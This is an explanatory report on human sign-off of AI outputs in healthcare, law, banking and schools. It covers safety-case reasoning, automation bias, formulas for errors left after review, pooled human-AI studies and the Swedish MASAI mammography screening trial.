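# AI with human review in healthcare, law, banking and education: how it is used, how it fails, and where the safety case is weakest

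## How AI with human review works, and what a safety case must show

In hospitals, law firms, banks and schools, artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work that professionals once did alone, and a professional checks the result. A program writes up a consultation and the doctor signs the note. A program flags a card payment and an analyst decides whether to block it. Human review, or sign-off, means a person checks an AI output and approves, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. According to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, human review is the safeguard that people most often propose for AI in high-stakes work.

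Review is one form of human oversight, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and a signature on a form does not show either.

### What the AI does and where the person stands

In these workflows, AI sorts cases, drafts text, recommends decisions or gives scores. Sorting cases by risk or priority is called triage, and it determines how much human attention each case gets. For example, software may move a head scan with a probable bleed to the front of the queue. Drafting produces a note, letter or brief for a professional to correct and adopt. A recommendation proposes an outcome, such as refusing a loan. A score rates something, such as an essay or a transaction, and someone then decides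 what to do about it. These jobs can overlap. A bank that automatically closes every alert below a certain score is using the score both to triage alerts and to make the final decision on those it closes.

The AI's task affects how easily a reviewer can notice its errors. When it drafts text, a false sentence is on the page for the reviewer to see. When it scores essays, a wrong score looks the same as a right one until someone marks the essay again. When it ranks cases, one that it wrongly puts at the bottom of the list may never be reviewed.

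The reviewer can check every output, only those the system flags, or a sample, or can hear appeals after the decision has taken effect. In healthcare, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note, and requires users to review and approve every output before anything further happens. Banks usually want fraud detection to run without waiting for a person, and *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives it as an example of a task where people monitor and step in periodically. An examination board might let software mark essays, have examiners re-mark a sample and leave the rest to appeals. In law, the professional who files a document is supposed to have checked all of it. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, recounts a Florida appeal in which the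 lawyer said he had found the invented authorities in an AI draft and prepared a corrected version without them, but the uncorrected draft still went to the court.

Only a person who checks every output has a chance of stopping every error. Someone who sees only flagged cases depends on the software to flag its own mistakes. Reviewers who check a sample can estimate how often the output is wrong, but they correct only the cases they check. Appeals work only if the affected person notices a problem and has the means to complain, and by then the decision has already taken effect. "Human in the loop" generally means that a person takes part in each decision, and "human on the loop" that a person supervises and intervenes occasionally, but neither phrase specifies which outputs the person sees. Hopkins, whose background is in operational risk, would reject any risk assessment that lists "human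 review" without further detail.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

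For the AI scribe, the claim might be that the notes entering patients' records are accurate enough for safe care. The evidence might be an audit that compared three hundred notes with recordings of the consultations. Most of the difficulty is in the argument for why three hundred notes, signed by particular doctors in a particular month, support a claim about all the notes the clinic will produce next year.

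Safety cases grew out of industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). Industry already had safety standards by then, but they often rested on prescriptive codes (Kelly, 2011, *Introduction to Safety Cases*). An operator could follow every rule in such a code without having to explain why the plant as a whole was safe. A safety case must include that explanation. The rail, car, aviation, medical and defence industries have since adopted the method.

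After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Critics such as the engineer Nancy Leveson object that safety cases start from the presumption that the system is safe, which invites people to collect support for it. Hawkins accepts that this happens and answers that the people who build a case must also challenge it. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, while an undercutting challenge gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, a batch of signed notes with wrong drug doses would rebut the claim that signed notes are accurate. A log of doctors approving notes three seconds after opening them would undercut it. Every note might still be correct, but the signatures would no longer be a reason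 to think so.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements of this kind "fictional human oversight", meaning that control appears intact but has weakened in practice.

Healthcare in England uses both the idea of a safety case and the term. NHS England tells organisations that adopt AI scribes to prepare a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan. Practice may fall well short of this. In *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care*, Chueng cites a finding that in a typical NHS trust, three in four digital tools that influence care have not been shown to meet minimum legal or clinical safety requirements. Courts, banks and schools rarely use the term, but the same structure fits what they say about their own reviewers.

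### Five claims behind "a person checks it"

An organisation may argue that its AI is safe to use because a person checks the output. That argument holds only if five claims are true, and each claim needs its own evidence. Where a claim lacks adequate evidence, the safety case has an assurance gap.

The organisation must know the AI's error rate in the population it serves. A supplier's figure from somewhere else is a weak substitute. NHS England warns that AI scribes may do less well with some accents and dialects, with people who speak English as a second language and with people who have speech impairments, so a rate from one town's clinics may not hold in the next. The rate also applies only to the model version tested and the date of the test. Some tasks have no settled right answer, since two competent teachers can give the same essay different marks. Lee and colleagues observe that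 AI evaluations often resort to comparing the system with an existing human or automated process that nobody ever certified. A high error rate is itself a warning. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its self-assessment list for those institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), treats a system that needs frequent human correction as defective and unfit for use until it is fixed.

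Wrong outputs must reach a reviewer, which they do when a person checks everything. When software chooses what the person sees, the organisation assumes that the software can identify the cases it can't handle reliably. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists this among common flawed assumptions, because a system can register high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for handing the case to a person. Testing the assumption requires evidence from the cases that nobody would otherwise open. People can check a random sample of the cases the AI set aside, known as a discard sample, and estimate what it missed.

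The reviewer must then catch the errors. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs reaching a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. Gaube and colleagues break the task into three parts: signs of an error must be available, and the reviewer must notice them and interpret them correctly. The signs are often outside the document. Hopkins describes another case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated transcripts appeared to bear a real court transcriber's name, registration number and signature. Opposing counsel obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber, who had certified nothing. Reading the false transcript more closely would probably have achieved little. Reviewers also make false overrides, which change a correct output into a wrong one, and the catch rate does not measure these. The residual error rate, meaning the share of all cases still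 wrong after review, depends on the AI's errors, the routing, and the reviewer's corrections and false overrides.

None of this works unless the reviewer has the time, information and authority to act. The EDPS gives the example of Polish employment offices, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories from 2014 to 2019. Advisers had the formal power to overrule it, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The reviewer's authority must also extend to the end of the process. In the Florida case, the lawyer's correction had no effect because a different version was filed.

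Time is the harder problem, since saving time is usually why the organisation bought the AI. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* contends that, for general-purpose AI, saving time is incompatible with real oversight. With a narrow tool, the person only has to judge whether a score makes sense in a wider context. A general-purpose model takes over the analysis itself, so real oversight demands the attention and expertise that the tool was supposed to free. This argument holds where the only way to check an output is to do the work again, as with a summary of a long file. It doesn't hold in general, because checking can take much less time than producing. A lawyer, for example, can find out in a minute or two whether a cited case exists. Hopkins points out that a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but takes an experienced colleague fifteen minutes to check has moved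 the work to that colleague. He adds that this may still be worthwhile, so long as somebody can see it happening.

Finally, someone must notice if any of this changes. Lee and colleagues note that when an organisation builds on an outside company's model, the model may change without notice. A safety case therefore cannot assume, as a traditional one could, that the approved system will stay the same. The EDPS checklist calls for organisations to reassess their oversight whenever the system changes, because an update can make the reviewers' training obsolete. It also suggests tracking how many errors reviewers detect, and planting anomalies to see whether they respond. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes that testers place among real work, measure the catch rate directly. The human side can also change unnoticed, because the entry in the risk register will stay the same if case volumes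 double or two experienced people leave.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to stop looking for errors. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong suggestion without checking it against anything else. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which the person follows the machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person follows it while aware of that evidence.

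Checking takes effort and the machine is usually right, so skipping the check almost never has bad consequences. This explains the weak form better than laziness does. Earlier research summarised by Romeo and Conti found that people are more likely to trust a machine too much when its outputs are hard to verify, and that greater accuracy can make this worse. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that the effect is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. In screening, most cases receive that advice.

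Anchoring is the influence of a first suggested answer on a later judgment, whoever suggested it. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) follows the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in describing it as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the first value and do not move far enough from it, even when it is arbitrary. A teacher who sees the AI's mark of 62 before reading an essay will probably settle closer to 62 than she would have alone, even if she does not trust the AI. A warning that the AI often errs may therefore reduce automation bias without reducing anchoring. Asking her to write down her own mark first removes the anchor but loses much of the time saved. Some anchors are helpful, and Martínez and Martínez note that clinicians make better estimates when they start from the base rate,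 which is how common a condition is among the cases they examine.

People become less vigilant when errors are rare. When they search for something that seldom appears, they miss a larger share of it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute this mainly to people demanding more evidence before they report a find, because they have come to expect nothing. The effect also occurs in professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the effect to drifting attention, though they studied members of the public looking for letter shapes. Seeded errors should help if the cause is expectation, while shorter stints and changes of task seem better if it is mind wandering. All of this research concerns visual search.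 People who check drafts for false sentences are probably prone to the effect too, but these studies don't show how large it would be.

Human review may be weakest where the AI is most accurate. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 the irony that designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. A more accurate model gives the reviewer fewer errors to find and more reason to stop looking. The reviewer may then catch a smaller share of the errors, which can offset some of the gain in accuracy. A catch rate measured with last year's model is therefore weak evidence of the catch rate with this year's.

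### Questions to ask of each task

1. Which job does the AI do, and which of its outputs does a person see before they take effect?
2. How often is the AI wrong on the cases this organisation handles, and which model, at what date, does the figure describe?
3. What happens to the cases that no one looks at, and has anyone checked a discard sample?
4. What share of the wrong outputs do reviewers correct under ordinary working conditions, and how often do they turn a right answer into a wrong one?
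5. Does the reviewer see the AI's answer before forming a view, and is there an independent source to check it against?
6. How long does the reviewer have for each case, can they overrule the AI without penalty, and does their correction reach the final version?
7. If the model, the caseload or the staff changed next month, who would notice that review had got worse, and from what evidence?

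## How to calculate what a review step catches

An organisation can calculate the residual error rate from five quantities. Let *e* be the AI's error rate. Let *a* be the share of its wrong outputs that reach a reviewer, and *b* the share of its right outputs that do. Let *c* be the catch rate, and *f* the false override rate, which is the share of right outputs reaching a reviewer that the reviewer makes wrong.

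### The formula

A case can end up wrong because the AI got it wrong and nobody corrected it. Reviewers see a share a of the wrong outputs and correct a share c of those, so e(1 − a·c) remains. A case can also end up wrong because the AI got it right and a reviewer spoiled it, which happens in (1 − e)·b·f of all cases. The residual error rate r is the sum:

r = e(1 − a·c) + (1 − e)·b·f

In this illustrative example, an AI handles 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the outputs they check and spoil 0.5% of the right ones. If they check every output (a and b are both 1), they correct 120 of the 200 errors, miss 80, and spoil 49 of the 9,800 right outputs, which leaves 129 errors.

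Now suppose the reviewers see only the 20% of cases that the software flags, and that these contain half the errors. In the last row of the table, the model is better, with an error rate of 0.2%, and reviewers check every case, but their catch rate has dropped to 30%.

| Arrangement | AI errors | Corrected | Missed | Added by reviewers | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
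| Full review | 200 | 120 | 80 | 49 | 129 |
| Review of the flagged fifth | 200 | 60 | 140 | about 10 | about 150 |
| Full review, better model | 20 | 6 | 14 | about 50 | about 64 |

Flagging looks efficient here, because checking the other 8,000 cases as well would remove only about 21 more errors on balance, or one for every 390 cases checked. But this depends on how well the flag picks out errors. If it did no better than chance, the flagged fifth of cases would contain a fifth of the errors, and about 186 errors would remain after review.

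### When review adds more errors than it removes

With the better model, review more than triples the number of errors, from 20 to about 64. Review reduces errors only if

a·e·c > b·(1 − e)·f

The left side is the errors that reviewers remove, and the right side is the errors they add. With full review, the condition simplifies to e > f/(c + f). At a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 0.5%, the AI has to be wrong in more than 0.83% of cases for full review to remove more errors than it adds. The lapse in vigilance is therefore not the main problem in the last row, because if the catch rate had stayed at 60%, reviewers would have removed 12 errors and still added 50. At a catch rate of 30%, they would remove more errors than they add only if they changed fewer than one in about 1,660 right outputs to a wrong one.

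The example is pessimistic in one respect, because it holds the false override rate constant. A reviewer who has stopped looking for errors has probably also stopped making unnecessary changes, and one who approves everything unread has a catch rate and a false override rate of zero. An organisation can also lower the false override rate by telling reviewers to change only what they can show to be wrong, but they will then let through some doubtful outputs that they would otherwise have corrected. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) points to a similar arrangement, in which one party is responsible only for catching the other's "obvious" errors.

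Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose an error that a reviewer corrects would have done harm H, and a false override does harm K. Review then does more good than harm if a·e·c·H is greater than b·(1 − e)·f·K. With the better model, H must be more than about eight times K. The harm from a missed cancer could well exceed the harm from an unnecessary second appointment by that much, but other errors may not meet the threshold. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, inferred from radiologists' decisions about chest X-rays that they typically treated a missed finding as only twice as bad as a false alarm.

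The harm from a wrong override also depends on its direction. A reviewer who dismisses a correct alarm causes a cancer to be missed, so H and K may be the same harm. Where missed cases and false alarms differ greatly in harm, it is safer to do the calculation separately for the cases the AI labels positive and those it labels negative.

### When the AI and the reviewer fail on the same cases

A mistake gets through review only if both the AI and the professional are wrong. If the two fail independently, you can calculate how often this happens by multiplying their error rates. For example, if the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and a professional working alone is wrong in 5%, both are wrong in 0.1%, or 10 cases in 10,000. But they usually have some difficulties in common, such as a blurred image, an ambiguous contract clause or a patient who mumbles, and then multiplying gives the wrong answer.

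Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 cases are hard. The AI gets 11% of the hard cases and 1% of the easy ones wrong, which still makes 2% overall. The professional gets 32% of the hard cases and 2% of the easy ones wrong, which still makes 5%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong in about 35 hard cases and 2 easy ones, for a total of 37, nearly four times what the shortcut predicts.

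The example still assumes that the professional judges as well after seeing the AI's answer as before, and that assumption often fails. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a purported AI gave a wrong suggestion. Using the 80% accuracy as the catch rate would therefore have greatly overestimated how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. Experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell.

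The catch rate has to come from cases where the AI was wrong and the reviewer saw its answer, whether through seeded errors or some other test. The reviewer's general skill is a poor substitute. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* makes the same point mathematically. Even if the person and the AI each know how confident to be, that isn't enough to determine when one should defer to the other, because that depends on how their predictions are related.

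*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI as an independent source although both rely on some of the same evidence. The effect depends on the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, the person still gains from seeing the AI's answer. At intermediate levels, the person counts the shared evidence twice, so a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a stronger AI makes up for the mistake. When overlap is high, it is always better to leave the decision to either the person or the AI alone. These results are theoretical, but an experiment with radiologists found much the same mistake.

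### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw the AI's probability for each finding. Accuracy was judged against the assessments of five experienced chest specialists. The AI, an academic model from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it.

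Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' readings on average, and it slowed them by about 4%. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did help. The predictions had no average benefit because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI predicted with confidence that a finding was absent and got worse when its prediction was uncertain.

The researchers attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which is the reverse of automation bias. On its own, this mistake would only have lost some of the AI's benefit. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although both readings were based on the same image. A faint shadow that worries the radiologist and also raises the AI's probability estimate is still only one piece of evidence.

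Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. When the AI was confident that nothing was there, seeing its prediction helped the radiologist, but the AI alone did better still and took no human time. When the AI was unsure, the radiologist did better without it. When the researchers assumed a very heavy penalty for missed findings, the best plan for one common finding sent about half the cases to radiologists, mostly without AI help.

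The conclusion depends on how people used the tool, and that might change. The researchers estimate that someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, and they suggest that training or experience might recover part of that gain. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring proposed building AI that concentrates on information the person is not already using. The researchers also leave open whether the result carries over to generative AI. It may not carry over well to drafting, where the reviewer compares words with a source rather than weighing a probability.

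*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a follow-up, kept the main advice but changed part of the explanation. It asked members of the US public to judge whether factual statements were true, with help from GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024. People got 68.9% right without the AI's assessment and 72.3% when they saw it for every statement. The best policy let the AI decide wherever it was fairly confident and gave people the rest, which raised accuracy to 74.9%. Whether people saw the AI's assessment for those remaining statements made almost no difference.

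These participants also made too little use of the AI. They judged its reliability about right but overrated their own information, whereas the radiology study attributed the underuse to underweighting the AI. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely undecided. Reviewers who hurry when the AI is confident will miss the mistakes it makes in those cases.

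Sending only uncertain cases to people works only if the AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers could adjust GPT-4o's confidence using about 42,000 statements whose truth they already knew, but few clinics or law firms have a comparable dataset. People also add less accuracy as models improve. Using figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the researchers estimated that the best mix of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. That estimate assumes people behave as they did in 2024, and it concerns laypeople checking facts, who have less to add than a doctor who has examined the patient.

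### What the reviews of many experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

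The combination of person and AI beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

We can apply the residual error formula to one of the experiments, which shows both outcomes. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. The error rate rose from 27% to 31%, so people must have changed at least 5.5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its errors. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. The error rate fell from 27% to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors.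 These percentages are minimums because comparing accuracy before and after review gives only the difference between errors removed and errors added.

There are good reasons not to treat the 2024 average as a verdict on human review. The researchers don't conclude that combining people and AI is a bad idea, and they note that the comparison with people alone is still useful where law or ethics rules out full automation. In nearly all the experiments, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workflow. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect in either direction.

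The problem persists in newer evidence, however. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, since few experiments also test the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the analysis can't establish that dividing the work was the cause.

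Some human-AI teams beat both the person and the AI working alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with two AI responses to consult. The teams got 81.7% right, against slightly more than a third for people alone and a little over half for an AI picked at random. Always picking the better AI for each question would have got only about three quarters right. The teams did better than the 2024 pattern would predict for people so much weaker than the AI. One possible reason is that two AI answers can disagree, which warns the person to be careful, while a doctor with a single draft note gets no such warning.

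The right comparison for a bank or hospital that already relies on an AI and wants to know whether sign-off adds anything is with the AI alone. The pooled results don't show that sign-off generally improves on it. However, most of these experiments measured people making a fresh choice with AI advice, which probably produces more false overrides than a professional correcting a draft would.

### How many checks it takes

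A small check may find no errors even when some exist. Suppose a clinic checks 300 randomly chosen AI-drafted notes against recordings and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The clinic can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/300, or 1%.

This is called the rule of three. Medical writers have discussed it since at least 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug regulators use it for side effects that no trial participant experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99%, for instance, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

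A perfect result on a small sample can be weaker evidence than it looks. In the flagging example, 100 of the 8,000 unflagged cases were wrong. A discard sample of 100 cases would miss all of those errors 28% of the time, and even a sample of 300 with no errors would be consistent with up to 80 errors among the 8,000. A reviewer who catches all of 30 seeded errors may still miss up to a tenth of such errors. Checking for false overrides takes the largest samples. To show that reviewers of the better model spoil fewer than one right output in 1,660, an auditor would have to examine about 5,000 right outputs and find none spoiled.

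The rule also applies to each subgroup. If 60 of the clinic's 300 notes came from patients who speak English as a second language, the limit for those patients is 5%, not 1%. The limit holds only if the checkers recognise every error. If they notice only 60% of errors, a check of 300 notes that finds no errors is worth no more than a perfect check of 180, and the limit for the whole clinic rises to about 1.7%.

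## Sorting mammograms in breast cancer screening

Screening programmes use mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, to look for early cancer in women who mostly feel well. In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each woman's images. The researchers then followed the women for two years to count the cancers that this process had missed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that such safety results are rare.

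### From double reading to reading by risk

In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every examination and decide whether anything looks suspicious enough to recall the woman for more tests. Difficult cases can go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide jointly. Germany requires the two readers to work independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, whereas in the Swedish region that hosted MASAI the second radiologist sees the first one's assessment. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a pooled estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is a small gain for twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

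The MASAI procedure kept the second reading for the examinations most likely to show cancer:

1. The software, Transpara version 1.7.0, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its calibration should put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 go to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 go to two. The software also flags roughly the top 1% as extra high risk.
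3. The radiologist can see the score from the start, but first reads the images without any marks on them.
4. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist then switches on marks that highlight suspicious areas, and looks again.
5. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her or refers the case to a consensus meeting. The trial's instructions were to recall everyone in the extra-high-risk group except obvious false alarms.

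About 7% of examinations scored 10, so more than nine in ten had only one reader. Only radiologists with over two years' experience could read alone, and examinations the software failed to score went to ordinary double reading. This is a cautious form of triage because at least one person still read every examination.

### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to double reading without AI. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

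*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what screening detected. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the two-year results. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the woman's last screening.

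| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
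| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The increase in cancers found is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 51%.

Interval cancers are the best measure here of what the AI and the radiologists together missed, because most of the other figures depend on which women the radiologists chose to investigate. If the AI gives a cancer a low score and the radiologist agrees, nobody takes a biopsy, and the case looks like a correct all-clear until the woman develops symptoms and a doctor diagnoses her. The count therefore includes cancers missed through a wrong score, a careless reading or a bad decision at a consensus meeting, but it doesn't show which of these was the cause.

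However, not every interval cancer reflects a reading mistake. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* puts interval cancers at around 30% of all cancers in screened women, and explains that some grow quickly after a normal mammogram or do not show up on one. In retrospective studies that Lång and colleagues cite, about 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. If that held in MASAI, perhaps 16 to 25 of the 82 had shown such signs. The interval cancer count also leaves out slow-growing cancers that radiologists missed in one round and found in the next.

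### What the 12% fall establishes

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presented the final results under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers because the method would reduce the work of reading mammograms.

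The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Since 18% is below the 20% limit, the trial narrowly met its standard. It did not establish that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers. If the method made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 41% of the time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also describes the fall as nonsignificant.

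The 20% limit was partly a value judgement. At the control group's rate, it would allow about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. Someone who cared less about saving radiologists' time might have set a stricter limit.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is weaker evidence of fewer missed cancers than it appears. About two-thirds of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Sensitivity also rises when screening finds more cancers that would never have caused harm, which doctors call overdiagnosis. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening round would have caught. Overdiagnosis probably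 doesn't explain most of the gain, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the low-grade in situ cancers most associated with overdiagnosis. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis directly, or deaths from breast cancer.

### How radiologists respond to wrong advice

MASAI compared two complete procedures, so it can't show how often radiologists corrected the AI when it was wrong. The laboratory experiment mentioned earlier, in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists, can show this. For that study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images. An AI appeared to suggest a category each time, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves.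 The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures in the last column are catch rates. The middle column implies that the radiologists also changed nearly a fifth of the right suggestions to wrong ones. At these rates, the inexperienced radiologists would get about 38% of the 40 test cases wrong, compared with 30% for the supposed AI. The very experienced radiologists would get about 29% wrong, so their review would barely reduce the errors. However, the experiment has no unaided readings for comparison, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to classify anyway.

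In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested a commercial AI product with ten NHS screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience and read mammograms first without AI and then with it. The final test set had 60 cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On normal images that the AI had wrongly marked, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on the unmarked cancers. It seems that experienced readers can dismiss a false mark, but search less carefully when there is no mark.

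### Why both results can hold

The trial and the experiments are compatible mainly because the AI seldom gives a low score to a cancer that a radiologist could find. Lång and colleagues broke down the AI group by score in an interim analysis, when it had about 40,000 women:

| AI score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | about 5,000 |
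| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 14 |

Suppose automation bias was as strong in MASAI as in the eye-tracking experiment, so that the lack of marks on examinations scored 1 to 7 cut radiologists' sensitivity from 71% to 39%. They found six cancers in those examinations and would have found about 11 without AI, so the bias would have made them miss about five. At that point, radiologists had found 41 more cancers in the whole AI group than in the control group, so a strong bias could have gone unnoticed in the totals. MASAI is therefore poor evidence that its radiologists resisted bad advice, although it is good evidence that the procedure works overall.

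The workflow probably helped as well. Radiologists formed a view of the images before they saw any marks, and two readers examined the riskiest cases. Radiologists also disagreed freely with the AI, recalling only 39% of the 655 women in the extra-high-risk group despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false positive rate as a sign that the AI had not introduced harmful automation bias. But that rate measures only false alarms, which the readers in the eye-tracking experiment also handled well. Data on interval cancers are needed to assess false reassurance.

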